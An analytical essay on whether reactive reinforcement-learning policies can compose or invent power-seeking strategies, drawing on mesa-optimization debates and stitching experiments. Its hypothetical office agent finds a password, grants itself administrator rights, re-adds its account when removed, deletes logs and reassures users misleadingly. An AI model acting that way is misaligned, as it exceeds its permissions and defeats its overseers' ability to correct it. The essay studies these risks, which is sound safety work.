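# Can reactive policies find instrumental strategies that training never rewarded?

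## What is a reactive policy, and when has a strategy never been reinforced?

A reactive policy is a learned rule that picks each action directly from what an agent observes, without first generating and comparing possible courses of action. A practised driver braking at a red light acts much like this, as do many computer systems that learn by trial and reward. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such a system can find a multi-step strategy that would gain it resources, access or freedom from correction, if training never rewarded that strategy. A system that plans could work out such a strategy, but it is less obvious whether a reactive one could find it. The answer depends a good deal on what "reactive" and "never rewarded" mean.

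### Policies, rewards and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, describes the basic loop. The agent receives a full or partial observation of its world and chooses an action. The world changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own. The agent also receives a reward, a number measuring how good the current state of the world is. Its goal is to maximize the return, which is the total reward over time. Many researchers discount later rewards, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

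The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions, written as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a game of chess or an attempt to repair a faulty program. Reinforcement is the adjustment that follows, in which the learning algorithm changes the numbers inside the policy to make actions that led to a high return more likely. A neural network uses the same numbers in many situations, so an adjustment prompted by one situation also changes behaviour in others.

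A policy can learn a strategy of several steps in this way even when the reward comes only at the end. For example, a program can learn tic-tac-toe by storing, for each position, an estimate of its chance of winning from there. At each turn it looks up the positions that its next move could produce and usually picks the best. It compares single moves, never whole lines of play, and has no model of its opponent. Against a short-sighted opponent, it still learns to set traps several moves deep. So a system can carry out a long strategy without long-range planning. But those traps were rewarded by many wins, and it is still an open question whether a reactive policy can find strategies that were never rewarded.

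### Controllers and planners

A thermostat follows a rule that turns on a heater when a sensor detects that the room is too cold. A chess program, before each move, generates many possible moves, works out where they lead and picks among them. Only the chess program is a planner, although both bring about a particular result with some reliability.

*Selection vs Control*, an essay by the AI alignment theorist Abram Demski, calls the two activities selection and control. A selection process builds a candidate, scores it, and tries again, often many thousands of times, before it settles on one. The discarded candidates use up only computing time. A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path and gets full feedback only on that path, while every turn changes which targets remain within reach. Demski places the thermostat, the plant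 and the guided missile between the bottle cap, which has no sensors, and the chess program. A plant achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, although no part of it seems to store a target. A missile may carry a simple model of where its target is going, but it probably steers by formula. The chess program belongs to both categories, because it must play each game well at the first attempt and does so by running a selection process before every move.

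Demski wrote the essay in response to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined "mesa-optimization" for the case where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This excludes bottle caps, as intended, but it also excludes plants and formula-guided missiles. Demski questioned drawing the line there, because a controller that does no internal search might still be powerful and might still push toward the wrong thing. He did not claim to have a sharp criterion of his own. He tried several, found counterexamples to the best of them, and ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more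 than two kinds of system.

During training, the learning algorithm tries out behaviour, scores it and keeps what scores well. A reactive policy is the controller that remains when training stops, and the question is whether it can carry out a strategy that training never scored. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives a reason to expect such controllers to be common. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the optimization during training and leaving behind a network of finely tuned heuristics. The same essay names Go, chess and shogi as games where this approach did not scale and where the best programs of the time added a hand-coded tree search.

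### From brute-force search to lookup tables

Many methods fall between searching and not searching. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski lays out a continuum of six. We can see how they differ by using each to find the value of x that minimizes y = ax² + bx + c, where a is greater than zero.

- Brute-force search computes y for thousands of values of x and keeps the lowest.
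- Heuristic search computes y at a few widely spaced values, then looks closely only around the best of them.
- Methods such as binary search exploit the structure of the problem but still iterate: check the slope in the middle of a range, throw away the half that cannot contain the lowest point, and repeat.
- Calculus goes directly to the answer. The slope is 2ax + b, which is zero at x = −b/2a.
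- A decision tree asks whether a and b exceed certain thresholds and returns the rough answer stored at the end of that branch.
- A lookup table holds a list of pairs (a, b) with the answer beside each.

The calculus formula, the tree and the table all work without generating or comparing candidates. For pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, the formula is still right, the tree gives a tolerable guess for many of them, and the table gives no answer. Knowing that a system does not search therefore tells us little about how far its behaviour extends beyond its training. How the system compressed what it learned matters much more, and Demski expects realistic strategies without search to compress a great deal.

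*Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* surveys early reactive systems that used the current situation to look up a prepared sequence of actions. It reports Matthew Ginsberg's 1989 objection that several domains have so many possible situations that an agent must leave most of its planning until it meets them. This is a good argument against writing every answer in a table in advance, but a weaker one against a rule that covers many situations at once.

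Demski proposed to stop looking for the point on the continuum where the danger begins. He uses "mesa-controller" for any learned policy that steers effectively toward an outcome, whether it searches, calculates or has memorised interventions that work. He argues that a searching policy and a memorising one are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the term covers any highly competent policy and so adds nothing to the word "competent". He would rather speak of competent policies, some of which implement search or learning. Demski partly agreed, and proposed that a mesa-controller must also not be "totally myopic". This would exclude a system that answers each question well without regard to anything afterwards, though he admitted he was unsure how to define myopia.

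Ngo's objection seems right as a point about classifying systems. "Mesa-controller" covers both the chess program and the thermostat, and anyone asking what a policy can do without planning has to distinguish them. The term is still useful for judging harm, where the result matters more than the internal method. Demski also raised the main difficulty with his own view: why would a neural network memorise highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on?

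### What counts as reactive

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) define a reactive policy in a way that fits current systems. It produces an action from a single forward pass of a neural network, that is, one run of the calculation from input to output. Their planner instead computes a sequence of actions before the agent moves. In their navigation tasks, each action takes one unit of time, and planning k steps takes a further αk before the first step, where α is the planning time per step. A reactive choice adds no planning time. (Their reactive policy also does badly in unfamiliar situations, but they deliberately trained it on a limited set of situations, so this result reflects their set-up and is not a general finding.) *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) makes a similar distinction between an immediate decision based on the current observation and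 a longer analysis that produces a coherent course of action.

The definition covers only what a policy does at run time, so a reactive policy may have been trained using a planner. For example, some programs use a policy to guide a tree search, then update the policy on what the search found. The trained policy is reactive when it is run without the search.

Recurrent networks are harder to classify because they carry an internal state from one step to the next, and some writers use "reactive" to mean "without memory". In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), a reactive policy uses only the latest observation, and the best such policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory. But the same work shows that a policy with memory can be redescribed as a reactive policy in a slightly larger problem.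 The agent's input becomes its previous memory and the new observation, and its output becomes its new memory and an action, so the policy has the form π(mₜ, aₜ | mₜ₋₁, oₜ). Having memory is therefore a poor test of whether a policy is reactive. A recurrent network that stores which corridor it came from is still reacting, while one that uses its internal state to try out routes before it moves is planning. Only an examination of the network's workings could establish that it plans in this way.

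Whether a policy is reactive should be judged by how it chooses acts that affect the outside world. A language model produces each word, or piece of a word, in one forward pass over the text so far. If it writes several pages of reasoning and then issues a command to a computer, the redescription in the last paragraph would treat those pages as memory and say the model reacted many times in a row. Used this way, the redescription would make everything reactive, and it would be a poor description of a system that set out a problem, worked on it and then acted. A model that writes a chain of thought before acting on the outside world deliberates at run time and is not reactive, even if it reaches its conclusion without weighing an alternative. Labiosa and Hanna likewise list systems that always reason before responding separately from systems that always act reactively. So when a reasoning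 model does something harmful and unexpected, the episode is weak evidence about what reactive policies can do.

A language model that issues its command without reasoning first counts as reactive, though there are two reasons for doubt. The model's many layers might carry out something like a search within a single forward pass, which is a question for experiment. And if the answer is long, the model can use its early sentences as notes for later ones, so a model told to answer directly may still deliberate a little as it writes.

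### Instrumental strategies and power

An instrumental strategy is a sequence of actions useful for reaching many different goals. Saving part of each month's wages is an example, because the money will help with a deposit on a flat, a course of study or six months without work, even if the saver doesn't yet know what it is for. Saving gives the saver power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from their present position. For an AI system, the obvious sources of power are money, computing capacity, access to other machines and not being switched off, since a system that isn't running can do nothing more toward most goals.

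Both definitions describe effects, not motives. A policy can carry out an instrumental strategy without representing any goal that the strategy serves, as a plant does when it stores starch. The question about reactive policies matters because, if they can seek power without explicit goals or plans, looking for goals and plans would not be enough to identify every system that seeks power.

### Four meanings of "never reinforced"

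A strategy has never been reinforced if no training episode containing the whole strategy led to an update that made it more likely. Strategies with very different training histories can meet this definition. For example, an agent that looks after a company's computers is asked to repair a printer connection, and on the way it obtains administrator rights. These rights let the holder change almost anything on a machine, including other people's permissions and the logs that record who did what. The agent finds a password in a settings file, uses it to log in to an account that manages permissions, and adds its own account to the list of administrators. Nobody rewarded it for doing this on office machines.

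In the first history, the agent trained on security exercises, where taking over a practice machine by these same steps earned full marks. This is transfer, in which training rewarded the strategy, but only in other settings. Whether the strategy counts as "never reinforced" depends on how narrowly one describes it, since training reinforced taking over a machine, though never an office machine. Transfer is the least demanding sense of "never reinforced", and a developer who gave the agent those exercises has little reason to be surprised.

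A strategy may also arise through composition, where training rewards each step separately but never the whole sequence. For example, some episodes might reward the agent for finding values in settings files, others for logging in to accounts, and others for editing lists of permissions when a user asks for it. For a reactive policy, the chance of carrying out all three steps in a row is the product of the chances of each step in the situation where it comes up. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the sequence occurs about once in a million attempts. If separate training raises each chance to 90 per cent, the sequence occurs in about 73 per cent of attempts, although no training update involved the full sequence. This calculation assumes that each step leaves the machine in a situation that the policy treats like the start of the next task it was trained on, which may well not hold.

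The agent may instead be built on a language model that learned to predict a large body of text, including manuals for security testers and accounts of break-ins. That text contains the whole sequence of steps, either described in words or recorded as the commands of someone who carried it out. Training made the model better at predicting those passages but never rewarded it for acting on them. This is imitation, which differs from composition because the model could learn the order of the steps from the text.

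The remaining possibility is invention, in which neither the strategy nor its parts occurred in training. For example, the agent might gain its access rights through a program flaw that nobody had described, using operations unlike any it had practised. What counts as invention depends on how large a "part" is. If parts are single characters, nothing is ever invented, because the agent has typed every character before, whereas if a part is as large as "break into a computer", almost everything unrehearsed counts as invented. The useful definition of a part is the smallest piece of a strategy that does a recognisable job, such as finding a password.

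These histories matter less for a planner. If its model of the world is good enough, it can generate the three steps, predict that they will work and choose them, whether or not it has practised or read about them. A reactive policy has no such general route, so whether it can find the strategy may depend on the history. Transfer requires only that the policy treat a new situation like an old one, which even a decision tree can do. Composition requires it to combine separate lessons, and imitation requires it to act on something it learned as prediction. Invention requires much more, since nothing at run time proposes a step that training did not supply. The histories are also hard to tell apart after the fact. If a model was trained on a large share of the public internet, a strategy that looks invented may have appeared in a forum post, and a claim that the model composed the strategy is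 only as reliable as the search for such a post.

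## Why might habits stop at what was rewarded?

Training makes rewarded actions more likely, so we would naturally expect a reactive policy to repeat those actions and do nothing very effective where they don't apply. Several separate arguments support this expectation, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### Strategies for an objective that training never set

Demski asked why a network would memorise effective strategies that its training objective never required. The network has limited capacity, and storing ways to take over computers would use some of it without earning any reward.

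*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the network memorises strategies for its actual training objective as compressed rules, which keep operating in situations where they no longer serve that objective. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, described a simple case in which an agent moves around a board, earns rewards by opening chests, and needs a key for each chest. A small network could do well by following the wall until a key comes into view and then going to the nearest key. On a board with many keys and few chests, the same network would gather keys it has no use for. Nobody gave it the objective of hoarding keys, but gathering them led to reward in training, so the hoarding is a rewarded habit transferred to a new situation.

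Demski also suspected that memorised strategies would include harmful instrumental ones, because these are common among strategies that work. If gathering resources helps with most training tasks, many of the stored rules will involve gathering resources. This plausibly answers the question about memory, though Demski offered no experiment. It explains how a policy could reuse a strategy that training rewarded, but not how it could find a longer strategy than any it had practised.

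### Stored rules in unfamiliar situations

Hubinger and colleagues argued that search copes better with variety. A system that searches has to find a good action only for the case in front of it, whereas training has to find rules that will work in whatever case comes up. They sketched the trade-off in a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates, so that ten bits narrow about a thousand candidates down to one. Training has P bits to spend. The environment contains N situations, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a system that applies x bits of search to each situation as it arises, and it divides the remaining bits among the N situations as stored rules. Each situation then receives a total of

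(P − f(x))/N + x.

As the number of situations grows, run-time search can supply more bits to each than stored rules can. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 bits and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. With 10 situations, stored rules alone supply 1,000 bits to each, and adding one bit of search would remove 10 bits of rules from each. With 1,000 situations, stored rules supply only 10 bits to each, while using all 10,000 bits for search would supply 100.

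The paper acknowledges that its model makes many questionable simplifications. The most important one for reactive policies is the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. Logging in to an account is much the same whether the aim is to repair a printer or to read the payroll, so training on one helps with the other. A thousand situations that draw on twenty shared operations may behave more like twenty situations. The paper notes in a footnote that N depends on how finely one divides up an environment. The model is therefore convincing for situations that have nothing in common with earlier ones, but much less so for new combinations of familiar operations.

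Barnett used another thought experiment to argue that dangerous behaviour needs no search. His "switch case" agent identifies which of several situations it is in and performs the actions stored for that situation. He imagined one that lands a simulated spacecraft. A landing pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training is also red, and the agent learns rules about red ground. If red lies to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50. If red lies to the right, it swaps these settings, and if red is directly below, it runs both at 35. If someone later paints a crater red and the landing pads blue, the agent will steer skilfully into the crater.

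Barnett thought such agents could become highly competent, since a stored routine might be as elaborate as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, disagreed. He accepted that a simple agent could carry its skills into a new situation while heading for the wrong thing, but thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would need optimization. He remained "pretty uncertain about that". To him, the switch case agent looked like an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. Barnett answered that one can make up an objective for any agent after the fact. If a person agrees to become a doctor when a coin lands heads and a lawyer when it lands tails, it is odd to say that the person is maximizing one quantity in both cases.

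Barnett's argument is weakest as a defence of reactive policies where it relies on these elaborate routines. Another participant pointed out that finding the fastest route to Paris normally means comparing routes. Barnett replied that the search was only a subroutine and that the fault lay in the structure around it. That is fair if the question is where the fault lies, but an agent that calls on a route planner is not acting reactively while the planner runs. Without such routines, Barnett is left with a lander that does one practised thing in the wrong place, which does not answer Hubinger's doubt about robust capability.

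A different reply questions whether capable networks search at all. Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour compact solutions, and search can be very compact. A general method for solving mazes, for example, takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that this considers how long a program is but ignores how much computation it takes to run. Training adjusts a calculation of fixed size (in his illustration, at most 50 steps in series and 100 kilobytes of working memory), so any part devoted to search is unavailable for better stored rules. He made an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. If he is right, modern networks owe most of their abilities to stored rules, so such rules must be capable of a great deal. But he argued from how training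 works in general and did not examine the inside of a trained network.

In the discussion below Vendrov's essay, Vendrov attributed human success more to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations, than to any individual's skill at searching. A commenter replied that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without a long process of evolutionary trial and error, whereas people built one without breeding generations of better engineers. This seems right. The builders of early steam engines had boilers, pistons and pumps to work with, but they also had some way to judge a combination before building it. A reactive policy has no way to do this, so it can produce a new combination only if its training has somehow made that combination likely.

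Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, described the limit more generally. A direct optimizer computes a fresh answer to each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches through moves. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from situations to answers, which takes a lot of computation to learn but little to use. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour, whereas an amortised one can go only as far as its learned mapping generalises. Millidge expected the amortised optimizer's behaviour in new situations to stay close to its past behaviour. He reasoned that a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 can at best produce present-day guesses at its contents. He allowed that a network might learn to run a direct optimizer inside itself, but thought the fixed length of a forward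 pass made a powerful one hard to build. Even if a policy stays close to its training examples at every step, though, it can compose those steps into a sequence that none of the examples contained.

### Strategies that training never tried

A learning algorithm can reward only what an agent does. A strategy with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode has only about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in 10,000 episodes, and reward can't strengthen it until it occurs. What the agent has already learned may lower the chance further. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for instance, an agent that happens to circle in a lagoon early in training scores points for doing so. It then circles more often and seldom reaches the finish line, so it has little opportunity to learn to finish.

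In an online debate among alignment researchers, one participant imagined a more extreme case. MuZero, a program that learns games and also searches ahead, is already strong at chess when its developers start rewarding it only for sending its king out, unprotected, toward the enemy pawns. The participant predicted that it would never earn the reward, because everything it has learned steers it away from positions where it could make that move. Searching ahead would not help, since its learned habits determine which lines of play it examines. The difficulty therefore also affects planners that rely on habits to guide their search.

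This argument explains why training would never reinforce the strategy as a whole, which was already assumed, but it does not show that the strategy stays improbable. Rewards for one kind of behaviour also change others, so they can make a strategy likely before it has ever occurred. This might happen with the agent that practised three steps toward administrator rights on separate occasions. The argument is much stronger against a strategy that includes a step which training made less likely or did nothing to make likely. Such a strategy might still occur by chance, since a one-in-a-million sequence will occur about a thousand times in a billion runs. But these would be isolated accidents, and they would not become more frequent unless developers kept training the system on its own successes.

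### Long sequences of steps

A strategy may be improbable even if none of its steps is. Suppose a strategy has ten steps and a policy gets each one right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The policy will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). With a probability of 0.9 per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. But if the strategy has fifty steps, a policy with the same 0.9 probability per step will succeed only about once in 200 attempts.

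These calculations assume that the policy gets one try at each step and that one mistake ruins the attempt. But a reactive policy observes the result of each action before it takes the next, so it can often correct a mistake without a plan. For example, an agent that mistypes a command sees an error message and will probably retype the command. When each try succeeds with probability 0.9, allowing one retry per step raises the success rate over ten steps from 35% to about 90%. When the probability is 0.5, one retry per step raises the success rate only to about 6%, and the policy needs three retries per step to succeed about half the time.

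Retries help much less when mistakes are permanent. A third wrong password may lock the account, and a strange login may alert the staff. A mistake can also put the policy in a situation unlike any in its training, where it is more likely to make another. The steps may therefore depend on one another, which could make success more or less likely than the simple calculation implies. The number of steps matters less than whether the policy can tell that a step has failed and easily try it again. It can do both when looking for a file on a computer, but when deceiving a suspicious colleague it may not notice the failure or get a second chance.

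### Errors without a common goal

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* also argues that a system with no explicit representation of an objective might pick up one harmful habit as a by-product of training, but that there is little reason to expect it to pick up another that serves the same end. For example, an agent might collect more passwords than it needs, delete logs to free disk space, and send its users misleading reassurances. These habits would amount to a takeover if they happened in the right order and on the right machines, but they would probably never combine that way if unrelated circumstances triggered them. Habits in nature can also have elaborate but useless results. A group of ants that loses its way, for example, may march in a circle, each ant following the one in front, until they die.

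*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides some related evidence from language models. The researchers generally gave models each task at least 30 times and calculated how much of the total error came from variance, which changes between attempts, rather than bias, which recurs. This share is 0 if a model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, the share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For science questions and programming, it was also higher in longer attempts at a given task than in shorter ones, so task difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

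Most of these models reasoned in writing before they answered, so they were not reactive. In an experiment closer to the reactive case, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimization procedure by predicting each step from the current state, and again the errors became less consistent as the number of steps grew. These results bear only loosely on Demski's argument, because variance measures whether a model repeats its mistake when it repeats a task. A reactive policy could make the same mistake every time it repeats a task, and so have no variance, even if its mistakes on different tasks had nothing in common.

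A policy's errors can also lead toward the same outcome without any search. Barnett's lander stores no objective, only rules about where red ground lies, but all its errors take it toward something red because every rule depends on the same misleading cue. A policy may also represent a goal without searching for ways to reach it. The method in Demski's calculus example combines knowledge of what to minimize with knowledge of the problem. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they said it was unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for this. Separate habits might also form a consistent pattern because the same few acts help with many tasks, a possibility that some theorems about power address. Demski did not think his argument was strong enough to justify ignoring misaligned systems that lack explicit goals.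 His argument does mean that anyone who predicts a coordinated strategy from a reactive policy has to explain what would coordinate it.

### When people respond

An agent that gains power will often provoke a response. If it adds its own account to the list of administrators, someone may remove the account, change the passwords and disconnect the machine. A planner could account for these countermeasures and look for a way around them. A reactive policy has only the rules it learned in training, and those rules are less likely to work the more a situation differs from training. People trying to stop the policy will tend to create situations that differ in this way.

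AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, plays extremely well, and Vendrov thought it very unlikely that it evaluates many possibilities before each action. StarCraft players respond to one another throughout a game, so if he is right, a policy can deal with countermeasures reactively. But AlphaStar had trained against many opponents, including some that its developers had trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses, so it had practised against the kind of countermeasures it later met. An agent that looks after office computers would have no such practice unless its developers supplied it, for instance in security exercises against live defenders. However, a very simple rule, such as adding the account again whenever it is missing, would get past some defences, and a policy that cannot adapt may still do serious damage before anyone notices.

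### Composition and invention

Several of these arguments have little force against composition. The question about memory is easy to answer, because the policy learned the parts for tasks set in training, and it has tried every part even if it has never tried the whole. Search has its greatest advantage over stored rules, and direct optimization over amortised optimization, when a situation calls for something unlike anything in training. The arguments remain strong against invention, because these replies all depend on parts the policy has already learned.

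The argument from length applies to composition because a long sequence of practised steps can still break down, especially if mistakes are permanent. The argument from missing goals also applies, because something has to make the steps occur in an order that gains power. Countermeasures matter for composition only if the policy has not practised a response to them. But the separate lessons must first combine, which depends partly on whether the learning algorithm can stitch, meaning join pieces of different training episodes into a path that no episode contained.

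## How can separate lessons join into a path no training episode contained?

Stitching is possible when a learning algorithm uses what it learned in one episode to judge an action in another. Drivers do something similar when they move to a new office but still join the highway at the same place. They know little about the new car park, but once they reach the highway they can estimate how long the whole journey will take, because they have driven the rest for years. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, uses this example to compare two ways of learning how good a situation is.

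Monte Carlo learning waits until the episode ends. It then moves V(s), its estimate of the value of situation s, toward G, the return that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)],

where α sets the size of the change. Temporal-difference learning changes the estimate after a single step. In place of G, it uses the reward r from that step plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, s′:

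V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Neither method needs a model of how the world works. The important difference is that V(s′) may come from episodes that reached s′ by another route. A reward earned in those episodes can change what the agent does in a state that never appeared in them.

### Four learners and one log

Suppose the agent that looks after office computers learns from a log of 300 episodes. Some involve a credential store, a program that holds passwords and keys.

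- In 100 episodes, the agent goes from the help desk to the credential store, then returns the credentials and receives a reward of 0.
- In another 100, it starts at the store, opens an administrator account and receives a reward of 1.
- In the last 100, it starts at the desk, finishes its task there and receives a reward of 0.5.

No episode goes from the desk to the store and then to the account. The discount is 0.9, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. We can compare what four learners would do from the desk.

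One learner copies the actions in the log and ignores the rewards. Half of the actions recorded at the desk are moves to the store, and half of the actions recorded at the store open an account. The learner therefore goes from the desk to the store and opens an account in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of its episodes, although no training episode contained that sequence.

Monte Carlo learning estimates the value of going from the desk to the store from the rewards that followed each trip. All 100 trips ended with a reward of 0, so the estimate is 0, and the learned policy finishes the task for a reward of 0.5 instead.

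Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s, assuming the agent takes the best action afterwards. At the store, opening an account is worth 1 and returning the credentials is worth 0. The trip to the store is therefore worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than 0.5, so the policy always goes to the store and opens the account. Learning these values may take more than one pass through the log, because if the algorithm updates the trip before it has learned what the account is worth, the trip keeps a value of 0 until the next pass.

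The fourth learner also uses temporal differences, but it averages over all the actions logged at the store. Half of those actions earned 1 and half earned 0, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the learner finishes the task.

| Learning rule | Value of going to the store | Choice at the desk | Chance of opening the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the log | Not estimated | Either, with equal chances | 25% |
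| Monte Carlo | 0 | Finish the task | 0% |
| Temporal difference, averaging over logged actions | 0.45 | Finish the task | 0% |
| Q-learning | 0.9 | Go to the store | 100% |

The averaging learner has also joined the two sets of episodes, since it gives the trip a positive value that no trip from the desk ever earned. It doesn't go to the store because that value is below 0.5. If more than 125 episodes had opened an account, instead of 100, it would have gone as well. It would also go if it learned that opening an account is worth more than returning the credentials, switched to opening accounts, and then recalculated the trip's value with that choice in place.

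Small changes in the method also affect the result. A learner would value the trip at 0 if it used the action that came next in the same episode instead of an average, because every agent that came from the desk returned the credentials. A learner that counts two steps of actual reward before using an estimate would also value it at 0. The discount limits how long a stitched path can be. In this example, Q-learning prefers the account to the task only if opening the account takes at most seven steps. With a discount of 0.99, the limit would be 69 steps.

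This assumes that the store looks the same to an agent that came from the desk and to one that started at the store. Perhaps an administrator had requested each new account. If the agent's observations include the request, then being at the store with a request and being there without one are separate situations, and a learner that keeps a separate value for each would not apply what it learned in one to the other. If the log leaves the request out, Q-learning joins the episodes anyway, and the resulting policy opens accounts that nobody requested.

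### Goals that no episode reached from the same start

Many systems learn from logs by imitating actions and linking each one to a goal. The algorithm picks a situation and the action taken there, then treats a later situation from the same episode as the goal. The policy learns to take that action in that situation when it has that goal. In the office log, this method never pairs the desk with the goal of an open account.

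Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, asked whether such policies can stitch. They noted that researchers use the word for several abilities, such as finding a rare but better route in the data, or improving a policy over many rounds until it no longer resembles the ones that produced the data. They studied the ability to find a path between two states that never occur in the same episode, which they called combinatorial generalisation.

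Their definition of combinatorial generalisation starts from a log of episodes, each produced by one of several policies. Imitating the whole log produces a mixed policy, which can switch from acting like one policy to acting like another at any step. It can therefore reach some goals from starting points where no single policy reached them. Combinatorial generalisation compares a learner's success on the start-goal pairs that the mixed policy connects with its success on the pairs that the original policies connected. A learner that stitches well does about equally well on both.

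A world with five states shows why the two sets can differ. One policy always travels from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. Another always travels from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. The mixed policy can go to either 4 or 5 from state 3, so it gets from 2 to 4 half the time. Ghugare and colleagues calculated the probability of drawing state 2 as the start and state 4 as the goal, when the goal is picked from later states and more distant ones are less likely. That probability is zero in the training data and (1 − γ)γ²/4 for the mixed policy, or about 2% when γ is 0.9.

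Even a billion more episodes from the same two policies would include none that start at state 2 and end at state 4. Imitation is guaranteed to work only for pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so it may take the wrong turn at state 3. Temporal-difference learning can find the right one by passing value back from state 4 to state 3 and then to state 2.

The copying agent in the office is a mixed policy of this kind. It opens the account by chance a quarter of the time, while a goal-directed imitator might fail to open it when asked. So a system that fails to carry out a strategy when a developer asks for it could still carry out that strategy unasked.

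Ghugare and colleagues also found that a popular set of mazes was a poor test of stitching, because most of the start and goal pairs in its tests already occurred together in the training data. Earlier successes on these mazes may therefore not have required stitching. In their own mazes, each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. Two imitation methods, one of them built on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), struggled to travel between regions. Ten times as much data helped the transformer very little, and increasing its layers from three to six had no effect.

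Changing the data helped much more. For each recorded goal, the researchers found a similar state in another episode and sometimes replaced the goal with something that happened later in that episode. In the office log, "go from the desk to reach the store" would become "go from the desk to reach an open account", and the recorded action would still be right. Across ten environments, this raised performance by up to 2.5 times. In one of them, the log came from two policies that each always fetched a different key. The researchers then asked the trained policy for a score of 2, which required both keys and which no episode had reached. The change in the data also improved the simpler imitation method's score on this task.

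Imitation sometimes succeeded without any help. In one small artificial world, three of ten trained networks reached a goal that the data had never paired with their starting point. Those three had learned to move up from that point whatever the goal was, which happened to be correct. The other seven failed because they had learned to move right whenever they had that goal, wherever they were. When the researchers changed the data so that moving up from that point was no longer always correct, all ten networks failed. A reactive policy can complete a new path because it ignores part of its input. Whether it does so may depend on which shortcut a training run finds, which is hard to predict from the data alone.

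### Episodes that never quite meet

The office example relies on agents reaching the same store in two different ways. Outside small artificial problems, an agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path will often cross itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path will do so far less often. A neural network can still connect two episodes that only come close to each other, because it tends to give similar situations similar values. If that is enough for stitching, Monte Carlo learning with a neural network might stitch episodes too.

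Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, lift a box or put one down. It draws its next action according to the actions' estimated values and doesn't compare longer sequences of actions, so it is reactive at run time. With each method, the agent learned from 500 million steps of its own experience, and the researchers repeated most of the experiments five times.

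The Quarters task divides a 6 × 6 board into four. During training, the agent had to move boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, it had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do by joining two familiar moves. This is exact stitching, because both moves pass through the same intermediate arrangement of boxes. With one box, a neural-network version of Q-learning succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse in the test than in training. But Q-learning got worse with more boxes, and with four it never succeeded in the test. One reason was that agents sometimes carried a box to the final quarter too early and left the others behind. This produced an arrangement they had never seen, and they handled it badly.

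The other task, Few-to-Many, used a 5 × 5 board. In one version, training always started with one of three boxes already on its target, so the agent had to move only two. In the test it had to move all three. The researchers call this generalised stitching, because the training episodes share no intermediate arrangement that would link the test's start to its goal. Four of the five learners, including two Monte Carlo methods, did nearly as well in the test as in training. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of Q-learning, which the researchers suspected had explored too little. Contrastive reinforcement learning, a Monte Carlo method that learns which states tend to follow which, also did well with four boxes after training in which it had to move only three.

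Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test for both temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. The standard network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the larger one had two blocks of four 1,024-unit layers. Bortkiewicz and colleagues concluded that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two methods. Ghugare and colleagues, however, found that extra layers made no difference. The two results are compatible because Ghugare and colleagues enlarged a policy that imitated a fixed log, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged a network that estimated values while the agent explored.

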